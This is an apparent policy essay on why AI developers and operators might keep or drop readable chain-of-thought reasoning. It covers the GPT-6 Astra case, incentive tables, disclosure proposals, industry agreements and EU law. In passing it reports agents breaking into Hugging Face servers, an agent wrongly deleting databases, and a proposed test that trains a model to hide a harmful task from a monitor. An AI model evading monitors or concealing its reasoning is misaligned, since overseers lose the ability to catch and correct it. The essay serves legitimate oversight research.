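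Knowledge of how models fail reaches even more people. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a critic of the model, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who noted that investigators had few ways to work out how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face other than reading chains of thought. Hugging Face had no say in how much OpenAI spent on monitoring the agents that broke into its servers. Other developers can read the published findings for free and look for the same weaknesses in their own systems.

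### The deadline example again

In the earlier example, an agent divided D seconds between planning and explaining. Planning for t seconds was worth 100(1 − exp(−t/4)) points, and explaining for e seconds was worth 30(1 − exp(−e/2)) points. If only a third of the explanation's value goes to the operator and the rest to other people, a purely self-interested operator values explaining at 10(1 − exp(−e/2)) points.

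The first moment of explaining now brings the operator 5 points a second instead of 15. Planning brings 25 exp(−t/4) points a second, so the operator should do nothing but plan until

25 exp(−t/4) = 5, which gives t = 4 ln 5, or about 6.4 seconds

With the full value, the agent started explaining once the deadline was longer than about 2.04 seconds. For every deadline between 2.04 and 6.4 seconds, the operator now drops an explanation that would be worth having. With longer deadlines it still explains, but for less time:

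e = D/3 − (4/3) ln 5, or about D/3 − 2.15

The table compares the two choices. Its last two columns give the effect of switching from the operator's preferred time to the time that is best for everyone.

| Deadline (seconds) | Explaining time, best for everyone | Explaining time, best for the operator | Operator's loss from switching | Other people's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.1 | 7.8 |
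| 6.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.7 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The most value is lost at a deadline of 6.4 seconds, where the operator would give up 3.7 points and other people would gain 10.4. A deadline of 20 seconds leaves enough time for both activities, and the operator's self-interest does little harm.

If the operator gets a share s of the benefit, the threshold is 4 ln(5/(3s)) seconds. This is 4.8 seconds if the operator gets half the benefit and 11.3 seconds if it gets a tenth.

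In principle, the other people could pay the operator to explain. At 6.4 seconds, a payment of 5 points would leave both sides better off. But nobody knows in advance whose records an agent will delete, so there is no one to make the payment. A law making operators pay for all the harm their agents cause would also work, because the operator would then count the full 30 points. But someone would still have to trace the harm to its cause, and an operator that cuts its agent's written reasoning also removes some of the evidence against itself.

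### Why a rival's choice matters

Competition adds to this problem. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue that models that don't reason in human language might perform as well at lower cost. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept reasoning readable, but each might give it up for fear of being outcompeted. Davies and Bearman suggest that most leading developers consider monitorability important but hesitate to pay for it without assurance that their competitors will too.

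In an invented example, each of two developers can keep its model's reasoning in text or drop the text to save compute. The table gives one developer's profit, and the other's works the same way.

| | Rival keeps text | Rival drops text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps text | 10 | 5 |
| Developer drops text | 11 | 6 |

A developer earns 1 more point by dropping the text, whatever its rival does, because it either undercuts the rival or avoids being undercut. Both therefore drop the text and earn 6 points each, although they would have earned 10 each by keeping it. A promise to keep it won't prevent this, because each developer gains by breaking the promise. Something such as a fine or lost customers has to make dropping the text at least 1 point less profitable.

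Now suppose that text is also useful to the developer, so that dropping it while the rival keeps it earns only 9 points. The best choice is then to match the rival. Both can keep earning 10 as long as each trusts the other, but a false rumour could push both down to 6. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to have had this risk in mind after the first reports about GPT-6 Astra's design. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

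The two versions of the example call for different remedies. If a developer gains by dropping text no matter what its rival does, only a penalty or a binding rule will help. If it just wants to match its rival, reliable information about what the rival is doing may be enough.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki, stated that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They were writing about the speed of automated AI research, but a company that gives up efficiency to keep reasoning readable also risks falling behind. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) list competition at home and abroad and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been heading for what could be record stock-market listings,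 although OpenAI has postponed its own while it works on safety.

### What happened with Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra comes closest to testing this argument. The company disclosed a substantial decrease in monitorability and released the model anyway. It wrote in its safety report that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" but, as Gizmodo noted, did not explain how it would define that limit. Davies and Bearman conclude that concern for reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

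Recurrent depth also had a commercial advantage. Kahn points out that it can lower the computing power needed for each request at a time when many businesses are complaining about the price of the most advanced models. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which broke the story, reported that the technique had improved Astra's performance. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because rivals might copy the technique and take it further. Forkast mentions reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are exploring similar designs, but this is second-hand, and companies can explore a design without ever selling a model that uses it.

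None of this shows that OpenAI gave up monitorability to save money. OpenAI researchers told critics that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. If so, it passed up some efficiency without any agreement from its rivals to do the same. It also published the unfavourable measurements and paid for extra monitoring.

The other leading developers have seen similar changes. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind called the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", though it still described the model's reasoning as legible. They also report that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. All three companies may be responding to competition, but reduced monitorability could also be a side effect of building better models.

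OpenAI's later research supports the second explanation. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines two warning signs: how much a model can do without writing anything, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that had become better at predicting text in their initial training could do more without writing, as could models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

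The release is therefore better evidence of what a developer does after monitorability has fallen than of why it fell. OpenAI had a finished model that it considered better aligned than the previous one, and it would have lost sales by holding the model back.

### What prices reward

Customers pay for reasoning by the token, so they have a reason to keep it short. At $40 per million output tokens, a lower effort setting that cuts reasoning from 3,000 tokens to 1,000 saves 8 cents per action, or $80,000 a day for a customer running a million actions a day. Customers never see the raw reasoning, so they can easily overlook its loss.

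On the earlier figures, Anthropic's fast mode costs an extra $24 for each hour of waiting it saves. Shortening a 3,000-token explanation to 1,200 tokens would save as much time as fast mode does and cut the ordinary price from 12 cents to about 5, so customers in a hurry also have a financial reason to ask for shorter explanations.

The effect on developers is less clear. A developer that charges by the token earns more when its models write more, so it has little incentive to shorten their reasoning unless customers compare prices per finished task. Under a flat monthly subscription, every extra token costs the developer money. Prices indicate the direction of these incentives, but not how strongly customers or developers respond to them.

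Developers don't always sell the cheapest option either, since customers can't turn off reasoning on some models. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI doesn't offer Astra without reasoning because it doesn't consider that mode worthwhile. This keeps some reasoning text in the product, but outsiders can't directly test how much Astra can do without reasoning.

### Why a developer might keep paying

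Written reasoning still improves performance. Models will probably keep needing text for long reasoning in the near future, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. While they do, a developer that drops the text loses accuracy on hard problems, so competition favours readable reasoning. But Pachocki and colleagues' results suggest that this incentive weakens as models improve.

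The text also helps a developer find its own model's faults. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, monitors that read only actions and final answers did far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers, because the same amount of misbehaviour does more damage as models become more capable. *Astra is hard to monitor* extends this to irresponsible developers, arguing that nobody will want to use an unreliable system. This argument works better for common faults than for rare ones. Customers will quickly abandon an agent that ruins one task in ten, but most will never experience a fault that deletes one database in a million.

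Customers also want to know why an agent did something, but a readable summary can satisfy them even if the reasoning it summarises is dishonest. Developers have reasons to withhold the raw reasoning text. Davies and Bearman point out that competitors could train models on it and that it sometimes contains dangerous information. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't recommend publishing it, because developers might then feel pressure to tidy it up for the public. Customer demand for explanations therefore does little to protect the text that monitors need. The Stack suggests that Astra's reduced monitorability may be an obstacle for European organisations, but this is a prediction and doesn't show that any sales have been lost.

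Criticism can damage a developer's reputation. In reaction to Astra, US senator Chris Van Hollen put questions to OpenAI's chief executive. Much of the early alarm was about the leaked design, and some of it faded quickly. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, first called the report "very bad if true". After Pachocki said the model's depth was limited, Larsen called this great news. The public knew about the measured drop in monitorability only because OpenAI had published it. If critics punish companies that publish bad results, other companies may test less or publish less.

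Finally, dropping the written reasoning may save little. Suppose the reasoning lets a monitor prevent one wrong deletion in every 200,000 actions, and each wrong deletion does $10,000 of damage. Leaving aside the price of monitoring, the reasoning is worth 5 cents per action. If the operator bears a third of the damage, its share of that benefit is about 1.7 cents.

| Saving from dropping the text (cents per action) | What the operator does | What is best for everyone |
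|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | Keeps the text | Keep the text |
| 2.7 | Drops the text | Keep the text |
| 6 | Drops the text | Drop the text |

The first two savings come from the earlier example, in which a model wrote 30% or 60% fewer tokens with the same computation per token. Rules are useful only in the middle row, because in the top row the operator needs no rule and in the bottom row a rule would cost more than the harm it prevents. Delaney and colleagues likewise argue that the choice of remedy depends on the size of the monitorability tax relative to the benefit to society. Nobody outside the leading developers knows how large the tax is for a frontier model, and the developers may not know either unless they have trained comparable models with and without text.

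### Industry norms

The mildest remedy is for developers to adopt shared norms. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Researchers from several competing companies signed that paper, including Pachocki. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed that developers

- develop standard tests of monitorability and publish the results
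- avoid training chains of thought to "look nice"
- prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning, until other methods give as much insight
- treat monitorability as a key safety feature when they choose algorithms, data and architectures

The second and third norms apply only "all else equal", when readable reasoning requires no tradeoff and a developer hardly needs a norm to choose it. The fourth norm goes further. In the Forum's example, a developer turns down a slight gain in capability because it would make the reasoning much harder to read. Even so, the Forum states that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. Its example is process supervision, which trains a model on its reasoning steps and might improve safety while making the chain of thought less reliable.

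The Astra release shows how much such norms leave to the developer's judgment. OpenAI followed the norms by testing monitorability and publishing a bad result. It can also argue that it weighed monitorability against the model's better behaviour in other tests. A critic who thinks it gave monitorability too little weight can't point to a numerical threshold in the norms that OpenAI failed to meet.

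### Disclosure

Davies and Bearman want developers to report the same indicators regularly, for example every quarter or with each new model. They scored 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on how informative each is, whether a method exists to measure it, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily a developer can collect it, and how likely developers are to agree to it. They then chose one indicator for each condition that monitoring depends on.

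Their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which covers disclosures up to mid-October 2026, gave the same result for all three companies:

| Indicator | What it would tell an outsider | Disclosure by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning, and details of the architecture | Whether the model still needs text for complex reasoning | Partial |
| Naturalness | Whether a person can read the text | Partial |
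| Faithfulness | Whether the text matches the model's real reasoning | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour the monitor misses | Partial |
| Uplift | How much reading the reasoning improves on watching actions alone | Full |

These reports would take little extra work, since the companies already publish safety reports and run many of the tests. A developer willing to keep text if its rivals do could also use the reports to check that they are doing so. But each company currently uses its own tests and definitions, so buyers can't tell from the published scores which model is easiest to monitor. Outsiders also can't repeat most of the tests.

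Outside access would help with both problems, and there are precedents. Davies and Bearman report that several developers shared raw chains of thought with METR for a pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access for a specific purpose. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share architectural information when it matters to a risk assessment, but warned that it could easily leak.

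Davies and Bearman acknowledge that a company could report falling scores and do nothing about them. Developers could also train models to score well without making them easier to monitor. To make such training harder, the proposal specifies what companies should report but not which tests they should use. A fixed test would make companies easier to compare, but it would also be easier to game. Davies and Bearman's own scoring is limited because they defined only the top and bottom of each scale and only two people assigned the scores, though about ten researchers reviewed the leading candidates.

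### Reports on architecture

Published test scores usually describe models that are already on sale. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would extend reporting to internal prototypes. It covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Part of the reason is that a company loses less by abandoning a design early in research than after building a product on it.

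Companies would report their models' opaque serial depth, which they could express as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. Outside evaluators would verify the figures but wouldn't necessarily need to see the designs. Redwood Research suggests that interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements could be enough. This would protect trade secrets but rely on employees to speak up.

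Companies would also share evidence about monitorability, and outside experts would review it about every six months. In one proposed test, a model works on an ordinary task while secretly trying to complete a harmful one, and a monitor tries to catch it. Testers would first give the model a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the instruction, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. A model that gets caught only at the first stage is much less reassuring than one that still gets caught after training.

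Each company would also publish how it trades performance against monitorability, and roughly how much research it devotes to designs that allow more unwritten reasoning. Rivals and regulators would then learn of a shift while the company could still reverse it. But this information is commercially valuable, and the first developers to publish it would help competitors that had revealed nothing. Depth is also an incomplete measure. Redwood Research notes that agents could share parts of their internal state with one another in ways that would be a concern for monitoring but add little to measured depth.

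### Agreements between companies and states

If companies profit from dropping text no matter what their rivals do, information alone won't stop them. Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements between companies, national rules and international agreements, and outline ways to verify compliance with each. Whatever the size of the tax, they recommend that developers publish monitorability results and that governments prepare to verify future rules. They also want researchers to look for ways to monitor the next generation of architectures, in case efforts to keep the present ones fail.

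Voluntary agreements are the quickest to set up, and some OpenAI staff have called for one. Jasmine Wang wants several companies to commit to avoiding models that reason mainly in their internal numbers. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that companies could make matching public commitments that, for legal reasons, are technically not an agreement. Any company could still leave once it became profitable enough to do so.

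The US government published a broader voluntary accord on 29 September, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as self-regulation built around independent audits and internal controls. On 6 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

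These audits could make monitorability claims more credible if the January standards require auditors to check them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. All six signatories are American, so the accord gives them no assurance about Chinese competitors.

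Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, prefers audits required by law. He compared the public argument about Astra's design to investors guessing on social media at the finances of a company with no audited accounts. Pachocki, in his September essay, called for widely mandated safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. A national law would bind companies that refuse to volunteer, but it could push development abroad. An international agreement would address that problem but be much harder to negotiate and verify.

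If an agreement to keep reasoning in text held for several years and then collapsed, developers might all apply large amounts of compute to the forbidden designs at once. Capabilities could then jump just as monitors lost access to the reasoning.

### Rules about designs or rules about results

An agreement also has to specify what it regulates. It could ban certain architectures, for example by limiting opaque serial depth. Or it could set a standard for results, such as allowing a company to use a model only if monitors still catch it when testers push it to secretly commit sabotage.

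A limit on architecture is easier to enforce than a test of results. A company knows a model's depth before training begins, so it can't argue that it has already spent the money. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, and a version that keeps its reasoning in text would be worth $200 million less. Obeying the rule before training costs the company $200 million. If the company trains the forbidden version first and then fails a test of results, it has to spend another $1 billion to train a replacement, which raises the cost of obeying to $1.2 billion, not counting the delay. The company would then be strongly tempted to dispute the test or adjust the model just enough to pass.

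Tests of results also cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. A chain of thought can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for, a benefit that tests for known kinds of sabotage don't measure. The harm from a new design may grow over several generations of models, so the company may already depend on the design by the time tests detect the harm.

But a rule about architecture might protect too little. A depth limit, for example, would not address the effects of scale and training. A rule about results would apply whatever the cause, and it would let a company replace written reasoning with a better method of oversight, such as a reliable way to read a network's internal numbers.

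OpenAI's staff disagree about how soon another method could match chain-of-thought monitoring, and about how much effort readable reasoning deserves. Joshua Achiam considers chains of thought too fragile to base long-term safety on and doesn't want their legibility to become a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful method shouldn't be broken before a replacement exists just because it will eventually fail. One of their colleagues predicted that tools for reading a model's internal numbers would match chain-of-thought monitoring within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, doubts this and warns that such tools might do better merely because written reasoning had become worthless.

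Rules about a model's design can work together with rules about results. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan that developers preserve transparent architectures, through commitments or possibly regulation, and demonstrate that any departure from written reasoning does not make the model harder to monitor. Such a departure would trigger the requirement, and test results would determine whether the company had met it. The scheme's administrator should set the passing score before training starts, because afterwards every party will have a large financial reason to dispute it.

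### What the law requires

Existing European rules don't require an agent to explain an action before taking it. However, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, by the time the model goes on the market. According to The Next Web, the report must cover tests, safety measures and any findings by external evaluators. It must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. OpenAI has signed the full code.

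This gives a regulator information before a model's release, when it can still affect how people use the model. But The Next Web points out that when a model stops writing its reasoning, only its inputs and outputs remain. A company could supply all five samples without revealing whether the model's reasoning had become harder to read, unless its test results covered that.

The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to build in logging, so that people can monitor risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A log can record when an agent deleted a database without recording why, and nobody has to read it before the deletion. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. The Stack reports an update to the Act on 31 August 2026, so a company planning its spending needs to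 check the dates in the amended text.

A duty to log could still make explanations cheaper. Once a company has built a system that records every tool call, also recording the model's stated reason takes little more than storage. Having someone read the reason before the agent acts is a separate expense, which neither the code's reporting duty nor the logging duty requires.
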